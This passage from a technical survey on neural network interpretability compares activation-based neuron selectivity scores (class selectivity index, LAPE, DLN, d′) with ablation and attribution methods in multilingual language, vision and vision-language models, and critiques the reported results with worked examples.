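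Shifting neurons worked much better than zeroing them. Shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, chosen by the probe-free ranking, made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% were wrong only in gender, as intended. Zeroing the same neurons made 1% of predictions wrong, none of them only in gender.

Antverg and Belinkov increased the number of shifted neurons until the metric stopped rising, then compared the rankings at that point. Each row of the table covers 24 comparisons (eight language and attribute pairs in three layers) and shows how often each ranking reached the highest value, based on their figures to two decimal places. They repeated the test in three single-language models because the XLM-R results were close.

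| Model | Probe-free highest | Linear highest | Gaussian highest | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

In M-BERT, the probe-free ranking was the best at finding neurons that change the output, although it usually did worst with probes. The Gaussian ranking, which was best with probes for small sets of neurons, was the worst. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as the probe-free one, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse. The best ranking also depended on the attribute; for English tense, the linear ranking came first in all nine comparisons.

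### Larger differences and larger shifts

There is an objection to using this test to compare rankings. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and the probe-free ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences. For an attribute with two values, the total length of the shift is

√(Σ (*α*ᵢ*d*ᵢ)²)

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between neuron *i*'s two means. The coefficients fall down the ranking, so for any given *k* the shift is longest when the neurons are sorted by *d*ᵢ, which is exactly what the probe-free ranking does. If the differences in its top neurons are twice as large as those in another ranking's, its shift is twice as long, even if the model relies on both sets equally. It could win because it disturbs the model more.

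Some of the results fit this objection. The probe-free ranking produced significantly more errors overall than the other two, including more errors unrelated to the attribute. Reversing the ranking had no effect on the output, but the lowest-ranked neurons have nearly equal means, so the intervention hardly changed their activations. This control would therefore give the same result whether or not the model uses those neurons.

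The length of the shift can't easily explain every result, though. The linear ranking won every comparison for English tense, which shouldn't have happened if length determined the outcome. But it needed more neurons to win (50 to 60 in M-BERT, compared with 30 for the probe-free ranking), which would have lengthened its shift.

A large difference between class means may also indicate importance. If later layers weight two neurons similarly, a neuron that changes by 1 between singular and plural gives them a stronger signal than one that changes by 0.1. But a coefficient of 8 moves the top neuron by eight times its usual difference, well beyond what the model normally receives. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every ranking a shift of the same total length, or by copying activations from real words with the other value.

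### Selectivity and activity in image networks

Hayne and colleagues compared probes with ablation in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They defined a unit's selectivity as its mean activation for a target class minus its mean activation for a random sample of other classes, without normalizing the difference. They defined magnitude as the unit's average activation over all images.

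They then sorted each layer's units into a 4 × 4 grid, first dividing them into four equal groups by selectivity, then dividing each group into four equal parts by magnitude. They trained a linear probe on each cell's units. Separately, they set those units to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked guesses. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks.

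The probes did best on cells at both ends of the selectivity scale, where units responded either much more or much less to the target class than to others. In all four networks, however, ablation did the most damage when it removed the cell of units that were both highly selective for the target class and highly active. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other cells mattered much. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, the damage was more spread out, and in MobileNetV2 highly active cells were fairly consistently important.

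The size and location of the damage varied between classes. Ablating the most selective and active cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved bookcases down by nearly 300 places. For juncos (a kind of bird), the most damaging cell to ablate was in the second-to-last layer, and no ablation moved the class down by more than 60 places.

Hayne and colleagues conclude that linear probes work reasonably well because the units they identify partly overlap with the ones the network uses. They also suggest that earlier studies found a weak link between selectivity and damage because they averaged over active and inactive units.

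The objection that zeroing some units is a larger intervention than zeroing others also applies here. If outgoing weights are equal, zeroing a unit with an activation of 10 changes the next layer's input 20 times as much as zeroing one with an activation of 0.5. Units that respond less to the target class are already close to zero on many of the images used to measure the damage, so zeroing them may change little. Fixing each unit at its mean activation would better test whether the network uses that unit's information.

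The grid also doesn't fully separate the two dimensions. In a ReLU network, *a* − *b* can't exceed *a* + *b*, so the most selective units must have at least moderately high activations. The most active quarter of these units may contain many of the most active units in the layer.

### What the index's denominator removes

The class selectivity index divides the difference between means by their sum. For two classes, the numerator is exactly the probe-free score. For a unit that responds most to the target class, it is also Hayne and colleagues' selectivity. Four invented units show what dividing does:

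| Unit | Mean, target class | Mean, other classes | Difference | Sum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Q | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| S | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Q ranks first by the index, with P and R tied, but P ranks first by the difference alone, with R far behind. P is both selective and active, like the units that did the most damage in Hayne and colleagues' experiment, but its high activity lowers its index by increasing the denominator.

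This suggests that the index may discard something that helps predict causal importance when it divides by total activity. This is an inference from two separate studies, because neither Antverg and Belinkov nor Hayne and colleagues compared a ranking by the difference with a ranking by the index in the same model.

A common attribution method gives a reason to expect the difference to matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses attribution patching, which estimates a neuron's effect by combining two quantities:

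effect ≈ (difference in activation between two inputs) × (gradient of the output with respect to the neuron)

The gradient is how much the output changes per unit of activation. A neuron scores highly only if the output is sensitive to its activation and that activation differs between the inputs. The numerator of the selectivity index is an average version of this activation difference. The denominator doesn't appear in either the difference or the gradient.

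The same formula shows why the difference isn't enough by itself. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The difference between the neuron's class means doubles and the gradient halves, so the estimated effect stays the same. A ranking by difference alone would move the neuron up, although its role hasn't changed.

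The inference also cannot explain why predictivity beat the index in RoBERTa. Predictivity ignores the absolute size of the difference too, so it should also have done badly if losing that information were the index's only problem. Its success suggests other explanations, such as the index being poorly suited to negative activations.

With more than two classes, the probe-free score is no longer the numerator of the index. A neuron with class means of 4, 4, 0 and 0 has a probe-free score of 16, while one with class means of 4, 0, 0 and 0 scores 12. The index ranks them in the opposite order, with 0.5 for the first neuron and 1 for the second.

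### Encoded and used information in newer models

Larger language models also encode information that they do not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe to find the right answer in a model's final layer for questions the model had answered wrongly. In one setting the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance, so the right answer was often still available just before the model gave a wrong one.

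One possible reason for such a gap is that later layers replace the information. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count objects, and it reads its answer from a special token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with about 90% accuracy. But copying in the token from another image's run changed the answer only in the final layers, not in the middle ones. They tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to the token in the middle layers, so the copied information doesn't last.

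Models can also use the information they encode. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) used probes to find where Qwen2.5-7B represents statistics of the text it has read, then copied activations between runs to test whether the model uses them. A restoration score measured how far the original output returned. On one task, the score was 0.756 after copying the whole vector in layer 26, 0.338 after copying only the learned subspace, and 0.015 after copying a random subspace of the same kind.

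*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) computes both kinds of score for individual neurons, which it defines as the output dimensions of attention heads. The first score is how much the log-probability of the right answer falls when a neuron is set to zero. The second is how much knowing which of eight bins a neuron's activation falls into reduces uncertainty about whether the text concerns computer networks. The second score does not use the model's output, and the two rankings can disagree.

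The same problem affects researchers who try to steer a model's output. They often use features that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to extract from the model's activations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored each feature on how well the words associated with it match its activations (the input score) and its effect on generated text (the output score). Features with high output scores were much more effective for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to produce it.

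Measuring causal importance one neuron at a time also has limits. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated single feed-forward neurons in a model with 250,880 of them and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning. The median change was 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that a disturbance the size of a rounding error would cause. Neuron rankings from different halves of the data agreed no better than chance.

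Ablating neurons in groups of 100 raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases, even though the neurons' separate effects added up to a decrease in all 50. In a model of this size, researchers may have to test a ranking on groups of neurons, because they can't measure one neuron's effect reliably enough to compare it with the neuron's predictive power.

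## Language models: activation preference against causal effect

Multilingual language models offer another way to test whether neurons that respond to a language also matter for processing it. Researchers ablate neurons that are active mainly for one language and check whether the model gets worse at that language. Several studies from 2026 compare neurons chosen for this language-specific activity with neurons chosen by attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron affects the output.

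Some of these studies measure damage, which is how far performance falls when researchers disturb the chosen neurons. Others measure specificity, which is how much more performance falls in the target language than in others. Disturbing neurons that are needed for every language causes a lot of damage, but the damage isn't specific. The damage can also be specific but small, if the neurons matter slightly for one language and not at all for the rest.

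### Activation-probability entropy

Tang and colleagues introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) in 2024. It scores a neuron by how unevenly its activity is spread over languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the computation:

1. Run text in each language through the model and record how often the neuron's activation is above zero.
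2. Divide each language's share by the sum of the shares, so that they add up to 1. Call the results *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.
3. Compute the entropy, LAPE = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

The entropy is low when the neuron is active mostly for one language, so the neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific. The table shows three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Active in English | Active in Chinese | Active in Vietnamese | LAPE (bits) |
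|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2% | 2% | 60% | 0.40 |
| H | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.40 |
| J | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.58 |

G and H get the same score, although H is almost never active. A later variant of LAPE subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability, which moves G ahead of H. J gets the worst score possible with three languages, and would get it even if its activation were always 5 for Vietnamese and always 1 for the other two. J would then separate Vietnamese perfectly, but LAPE counts only whether an activation is positive.

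LAPE is closely related to the class selectivity index. If we replace every activation with 1 when it is positive and 0 when it isn't, a neuron's class means become its activation probabilities, and both scores measure how unevenly these are spread. Probabilities can't be negative, so LAPE avoids the problem that the index has with GELU's negative activations. But LAPE ignores the size of activations and, like the index, the neuron's outgoing weights.

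### Gradient times activation

Attribution scores bring in the rest of the network. The simplest multiplies a neuron's activation *a* by the gradient of some output *f*, such as the log-probability of the next word:

score = *a* × ∂*f*/∂*a*

The product estimates how much *f* would fall if the activation were zero. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron. Researchers usually take the absolute value and average it over many inputs.

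The toy classifier from the first section outputs B + C − D + 0.5. A favourable review gives all four neurons an activation of 1, so the scores of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 1 and −1. Unlike predictivity, this score separates A from B. The estimates are exact here because the classifier is linear.

In a real network, the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−6*a*)), where *a* is the neuron's activation, and *a* is 1. The probability is then 99.75%, and the gradient of the log-probability times the activation is only 0.015. Setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability to 50% and the log-probability by 0.69, about 47 times that estimate. Gradient times activation can therefore badly underestimate a neuron's effect when the right answer already has a high probability.

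### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a model's output backwards through its layers. It splits each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next.

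In the toy classifier, LRP gives the same four scores as gradient times activation, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the constant. The two methods can differ in deep networks because LRP uses special rules for nonlinear steps and attention.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used LRP to look for neurons specific to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B. They recorded each neuron's relevance on many texts in a language, but they didn't rank neurons by how large it was. They ranked them by its kurtosis:

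kurtosis = E[(*R* − *μ*)⁴] / *σ*⁴

Here *R* is the relevance on one text, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation over all texts in the language. Kurtosis is high when a few texts give values far from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. Le and Li normalized these values within each layer and looked for neurons that scored high for the target language and low for the other two.

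Kurtosis doesn't depend on the scale of the relevance. If the relevance on the rare texts were 0.001 instead of 1, the kurtosis would still be 98. A neuron with a relevance of 4 on half the texts and 6 on the other half contributes to every prediction, yet its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. So although CRANE builds its ranking from attribution scores, it doesn't rank neurons by estimated effect. Le and Li use the ranking to find candidates and ablation to show which ones matter.

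### Equal budgets in LLaMA2-7B

Le and Li tested the candidates by setting them to zero and comparing the effect with that of zeroing the same number of neurons chosen by LAPE or at random. They measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language: MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and Belebele for Vietnamese.

| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test | LangSpec-F1 |
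|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | |
| LAPE, English | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 | 0.0013 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0 |
| Random, English budget | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 | 0.1270 |
| Random, Chinese budget | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |
| Random, Vietnamese budget | 0.4486 | 0.3269 | 0.3600 | 0.0603 |
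| CRANE, English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |

Removing LAPE's English neurons left English accuracy practically unchanged (0.4576 compared with 0.4579). Removing random neurons lowered it to 0.4249, and removing CRANE's lowered it to 0.3483. Without LAPE's Vietnamese neurons, the model answered ten more of the 900 Vietnamese questions correctly, a difference small enough to be noise.

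The last column combines damage and specificity. Let *D* be the drop in accuracy on the target language, *O* the largest drop on any other language and *S* the original accuracy on the target language. Any rise in accuracy counts as a drop of zero. Then

precision = *D* / (*D* + *O*)

recall = *D* / *S*

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, *D* is 0.3722 − 0.2233 = 0.1489. The larger of the other two drops was in English, so *O* is 0.4579 − 0.3517 = 0.1062. Precision is 0.1489/0.2551 = 0.584, recall is 0.1489/0.3722 = 0.400, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.4747.

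A high LangSpec-F1 doesn't require much specificity. If a set of neurons lowered accuracy by 0.12 in every language, its precision would be 0.5 and its recall for Vietnamese would be 0.32, which gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.39. That is higher than the score of CRANE's English neurons, even though the set would have no preference for any language.

Le and Li's own table contradicts their claim that CRANE consistently scores higher than both LAPE and random selection. For Chinese, the random neurons scored 0.1531 and CRANE's scored 0.0779. CRANE's Chinese neurons did the least damage in Chinese and the most in Vietnamese. The random neurons also scored higher than LAPE's in all three languages. Le and Li don't report how much the results vary between random draws, so it isn't clear how large a lead over random selection would be meaningful.

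Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25 on the other two tests, as it does on MMLU. LLaMA2-7B scored well above that in English but not in Chinese or Vietnamese, which affects how specific to English the damage looks. Removing CRANE's English neurons eliminated 53% of the model's margin over guessing in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. By that measure, the English neurons mattered more for Chinese and Vietnamese than for English.

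Removing the Vietnamese neurons reduced the model's performance in Vietnamese to chance, but it also erased 51% of the model's margin above chance in English and 67% in Chinese. CRANE clearly finds neurons that the model depends on, but the evidence that each set is specific to one language is much weaker.

CRANE did better on open-ended questions, where GPT-4o graded the model's answers from 1 to 10. It scored higher than random selection in all three languages, including Chinese (0.4582 compared with 0.1422), though its lead in English was modest (0.5337 compared with 0.4406). Before any ablation, the model's average grade was only 1.93 in Vietnamese and 2.37 in Chinese, so it had little room to fall.

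They also removed the same neurons from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version of the model trained further for conversation. Removing the Vietnamese neurons still mattered, lowering accuracy in Vietnamese from 0.4067 to 0.2867. But removing the English neurons had lost most of its effect, lowering accuracy in English only from 0.4720 to 0.4415. A ranking computed on one version of a model may therefore not hold for another.

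### Evidence in favour of activation preference

The title of Tang and colleagues' 2024 paper calls language-specific neurons the key to a model's multilingual capabilities. Le and Li's results with LAPE give that claim little support, but later tests on newer models gave it more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared LAPE with a new method that also uses only activations, testing both in seven languages on Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

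The new method, distribution-aware language neuron selection (DLN), drops the cutoff at zero. For each neuron, it measures how much area the activation histograms of each pair of languages share, from 0 for histograms that don't touch to 1 for identical ones. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If this overlap is small enough, the neuron counts as specific to the languages in the smaller group. Neuron J from the LAPE example, with an activation of 5 for Vietnamese and 1 for every other language, would qualify easily.

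The researchers tested a set of neurons by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target language and for the others. The reading test is again Belebele, and the mathematics test is MGSM, a set of school-level problems.

| Model and test | LAPE, target | LAPE, others | DLN, target | DLN, others |
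|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reading | 2.75 | 0.07 | 4.94 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 6.96 | 0.88 | 9.44 | 0.18 |
| SmolLM3-3B, reading | 2.46 | 0.14 | 5.56 | 0.15 |
| SmolLM3-3B, mathematics | 3.60 | 0.06 | 7.76 | −0.40 |

Both sets of neurons did most of their damage in the target language, so LAPE finds some neurons that a model uses for a particular language. DLN did more damage with fewer neurons. On the reading test with Llama, it used 2,972 neurons, compared with 4,587 for LAPE.

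Many of the neurons that LAPE selects contribute little to the model's predictions in the target language. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in Llama, including 3,598 that DLN did not. Replacing those 3,598 raised the loss on text in the target language by an average of 0.103, compared with 0.265 for the 989 neurons that both methods selected and 0.295 for the 1,983 that only DLN selected.

Both studies found that LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, DLN's English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Between 63% and 72% of them have a negative average activation for English, so a score that counts only positive activations can hardly detect them. LAPE did better than DLN in Chinese, though its neurons raised the loss by only 0.33. DLN's Chinese neurons raised it by 0.01, because DLN had assigned nearly all the neurons it linked to Chinese to groups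 of several languages. The largest group, 232 neurons shared with Japanese, raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

As in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, neurons with larger differences between classes also receive larger shifts, but here the researchers tested whether this explains the damage. They picked random neurons outside DLN's list, the same number in each layer, and shifted each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart on the list. Shifting the random neurons raised the loss in the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for DLN's neurons, and did just as much damage in other languages. Neither the size of the shift nor the choice of layers can therefore explain the damage from DLN's neurons. The researchers didn't run this control for LAPE's neurons.

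LAPE's English neurons mattered in a different test, where the aim was to make Llama switch languages while writing. The original language's neurons were set to their average for other languages, and the new language's neurons to their average for that language. With LAPE's 61 English neurons, the model switched into English 97% of the time but out of English only 1% of the time. DLN's English neurons with negative averages were better for switching out of English (75%) but worse for switching into it (71%). Switching measures control over the output rather than damage, so LAPE's neurons can help turn the output into English even though the model can do without them.

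LAPE also depends on where in the neuron researchers measure the activation. In Llama, as in Qwen, a neuron outputs the product of two numbers, only the first of which has passed through an activation function. LAPE normally uses this first number instead of the product. The first number is positive about a quarter of the time, with large differences between languages. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its entropy is nearly the same for all neurons. When the researchers chose neurons by the product, LAPE's specificity (damage in the target language divided by damage in the others) fell from 22.8 to 4.5, and DLN's fell from 273.7 to 193.9.

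DLN doesn't use the model's output, so its success shows that researchers can find important neurons from activations alone. Part of LAPE's weakness evidently comes from treating each activation as either on or off.

### Neurons that distinguish word senses

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found another activation score that picks out neurons with a causal effect. They studied words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and scored each neuron by the absolute value of *d*′, the difference in standard deviations between its mean activations for the two meanings. They call a neuron sense-selective if its score is above 2. By the formula that links *d*′ to predictivity, a neuron at this threshold would predict the meaning with Φ(1), or about 84%, accuracy if its activations were normally distributed. Their test is therefore close to a test of highly predictive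 neurons.

Fewer than 1% of the neurons in the smaller models passed this cutoff. Some may have passed by chance, since each word had only 5 to 15 sentences per meaning. With five sentences per meaning, about 1.3% of neurons with no preference would score above 2. With ten, which is close to the average, only about 0.03% would.

Ait Hou and Hwa fixed the sense-selective neurons in all layers at once to their mean activation at the position of the ambiguous word. They did the same to equal numbers of random neurons and "sense-blind" neurons, which are active for the word but hardly distinguish its meanings. In models with up to 345 million parameters, fixing the sense-selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as fixing the controls. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

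The changes were tiny in absolute terms, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.0001 and 0.001. This divergence measures a change in the output, not a loss in performance. Ait Hou and Hwa measured performance separately in GPT-2 (117 million parameters) by checking whether the model gave higher probabilities to words that fit the right meaning. It did so 73% of the time before ablation. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and ablating sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1.

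They also measured specificity in GPT-2, using the change in perplexity on sentences with each meaning.

| Neurons ablated | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for meaning B had a clear and specific effect. The result for meaning A is less convincing, because ablating random neurons caused a larger change in perplexity on the same sentences, although in the opposite direction.

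### Activation and attribution in vision-language models

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared many rankings at the same budget. They studied two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and introduced a score called HONES. It has three steps:

1. Find the attention heads that matter for the task, by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measuring how much performance falls.
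2. Multiply each feed-forward neuron's activation by its outgoing weights and measure how strongly the result points towards the right answer.
3. Disturb the important heads and record how much each neuron's contribution to the right answer falls.

A neuron ranks high if it supports the right answer with information that those heads supplied. The score needs no gradients. Wang, Hu and Jiang compared the rankings by suppressing the top 1% of neurons in each and measuring the relative drop in performance. The table shows their results for answering questions about images, the only task on which they tested every ranking.

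| Ranking | Based on | Drop in LLaVA (%) | Drop in Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | Activation | 11.33 | 5.00 |
| Mean activation | Activation | 6.82 | 22.05 |
| Activation-probability entropy | Activation | 3.20 | −2.36 |
| Direct logit attribution | Attribution | 7.40 | 9.80 |
| Neuron-level knowledge attribution | Attribution | 16.50 | 19.40 |
| Gradient-based attribution (QRNCA) | Attribution | 20.80 | 24.50 |
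| Group patching | Intervention | 18.00 | 20.05 |
| HONES | Attribution and intervention | 27.30 | 36.50 |
| Random | | 0.85 | 2.45 |

HONES did the most damage in both models, and the rankings based on attribution or intervention mostly beat those based on activation. But measuring a neuron's contribution to the output doesn't guarantee a better ranking than measuring its activity. In Qwen, ranking neurons by mean activation did more damage than three of the four established alternatives to activation scores. Direct logit attribution, which counts what a neuron adds directly to the answer but not its effect on later layers, did less damage than one activation ranking in each model. HONES did much less damage without its first and third steps, at 10.20% in LLaVA and 11.00% in Qwen.

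The entropy score, which works like LAPE, came last among the rankings in both models. In Qwen, removing its top neurons slightly improved performance. Wang, Hu and Jiang also divided HONES's top neurons by how many of the four tasks they ranked high for, and found that removing neurons shared between tasks generally did more damage than removing neurons specific to one. This may explain the entropy score's poor result, because it favors neurons active in a single task and so tends to leave out the shared ones. The same could be true of LAPE in LLaMA2-7B, where a random set would include some neurons necessary for every language and LAPE's set would include few.

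They repeated the comparison of HONES, the activation rankings and random neurons on reading text in images, writing captions and matching images to text. Averaged over the four tasks, HONES lowered performance by 18.38% in LLaVA and 21.91% in Qwen, while the best activation ranking lowered it by 8.89% and 12.02%. The averages for the activation rankings need some caution because, on reading text, all three have exactly the same figures for both models (10.40, 15.50 and −1.87), which looks like a copying error.

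### When the attribution method changes the result

Choosing neurons by activation preference rather than attribution can also change which language appears to depend on its own neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the 17-model audit described earlier, chose neurons for Chinese and English using 32 sentences in each language, set the top neurons to zero and measured the rise in loss on 12 other sentences. It then compared the rise in the target language with the rise in the other language.

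When neurons were ranked by gradient times activation, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. The test was repeated in nine models with neurons ranked by how much their activation differs between the two languages. Removing the Chinese neurons had a language-specific effect in seven of the nine, as did removing the English neurons.

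The outcome measure stayed the same, so the difference must come from the ranking. With attribution scores, Chinese seems to have its own neurons and English mostly doesn't, but with activation scores the two languages look alike. Activation preference found specific English neurons in a larger share of models, although the second test covered fewer models. Attribution may have found them less often because the neurons with the largest effect on English text also matter for Chinese. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the English neurons chosen by attribution hurt Chinese more than English.

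### Groups of neurons that work together

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) contains the widest comparison of activation and attribution scores in a language model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many different texts. For each prompt, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups they call communities.

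They then tested the communities on new prompts. A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests within some set of layers:

- Removing the community changes the model's prediction substantially.
- Removing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers also changes it substantially.
- Removing all of them except the community hardly changes it.

The last two tests also kept a few neurons that rank high on a large share of all prompts. The outcome is coverage, the share of prompts that at least one community explains. Coverage doesn't measure damage, because a community whose removal does enormous harm still fails if the layers can't work with that community alone.

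The table shows coverage for eight scores, each applied to a million prompts. Standardized activations are measured in standard deviations from each neuron's mean.

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94 |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04 |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88 |
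| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74 |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31 |
| Activation × length of the outgoing weights | 2.74 |
| Activation alone | 2.72 |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53 |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91 |

Every score that includes a gradient explained at least twice as many prompts as any score without one. Multiplying a gradient-based score by activation raised coverage further, from 6.31% to 9.94%.

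Multiplying the activation scores by the length of each neuron's outgoing weights made almost no difference. A neuron can add a large vector to the token without changing the prediction if later layers don't respond to that vector. The gradient measures this response. Standardizing each neuron's activations, which removes the advantage of neurons that are always highly active, didn't improve coverage either, so those neurons weren't what held the activation scores back.

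The activation scores did slightly worse than the shuffled communities but aren't necessarily worse than chance, because the shuffled communities are a much harder baseline than random neurons. Shilov and colleagues made them by swapping neurons, within each layer, between the communities that gradient times activation had found, so the shuffled groups still consist of neurons with high attribution scores.

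A high attribution score doesn't mean that a neuron is necessary by itself. One community consists of six neurons that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing these neurons, with most other feed-forward neurons in their layers already switched off. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.06 with all six in place and 4.56 with none.

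Keeping only one neuron, in layer 14, achieved most of the reduction in divergence, bringing it down to 0.68. Yet removing any one of the six neurons while keeping the other five had almost no effect. Like the duplicate neurons E and F, they can substitute for one another. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.
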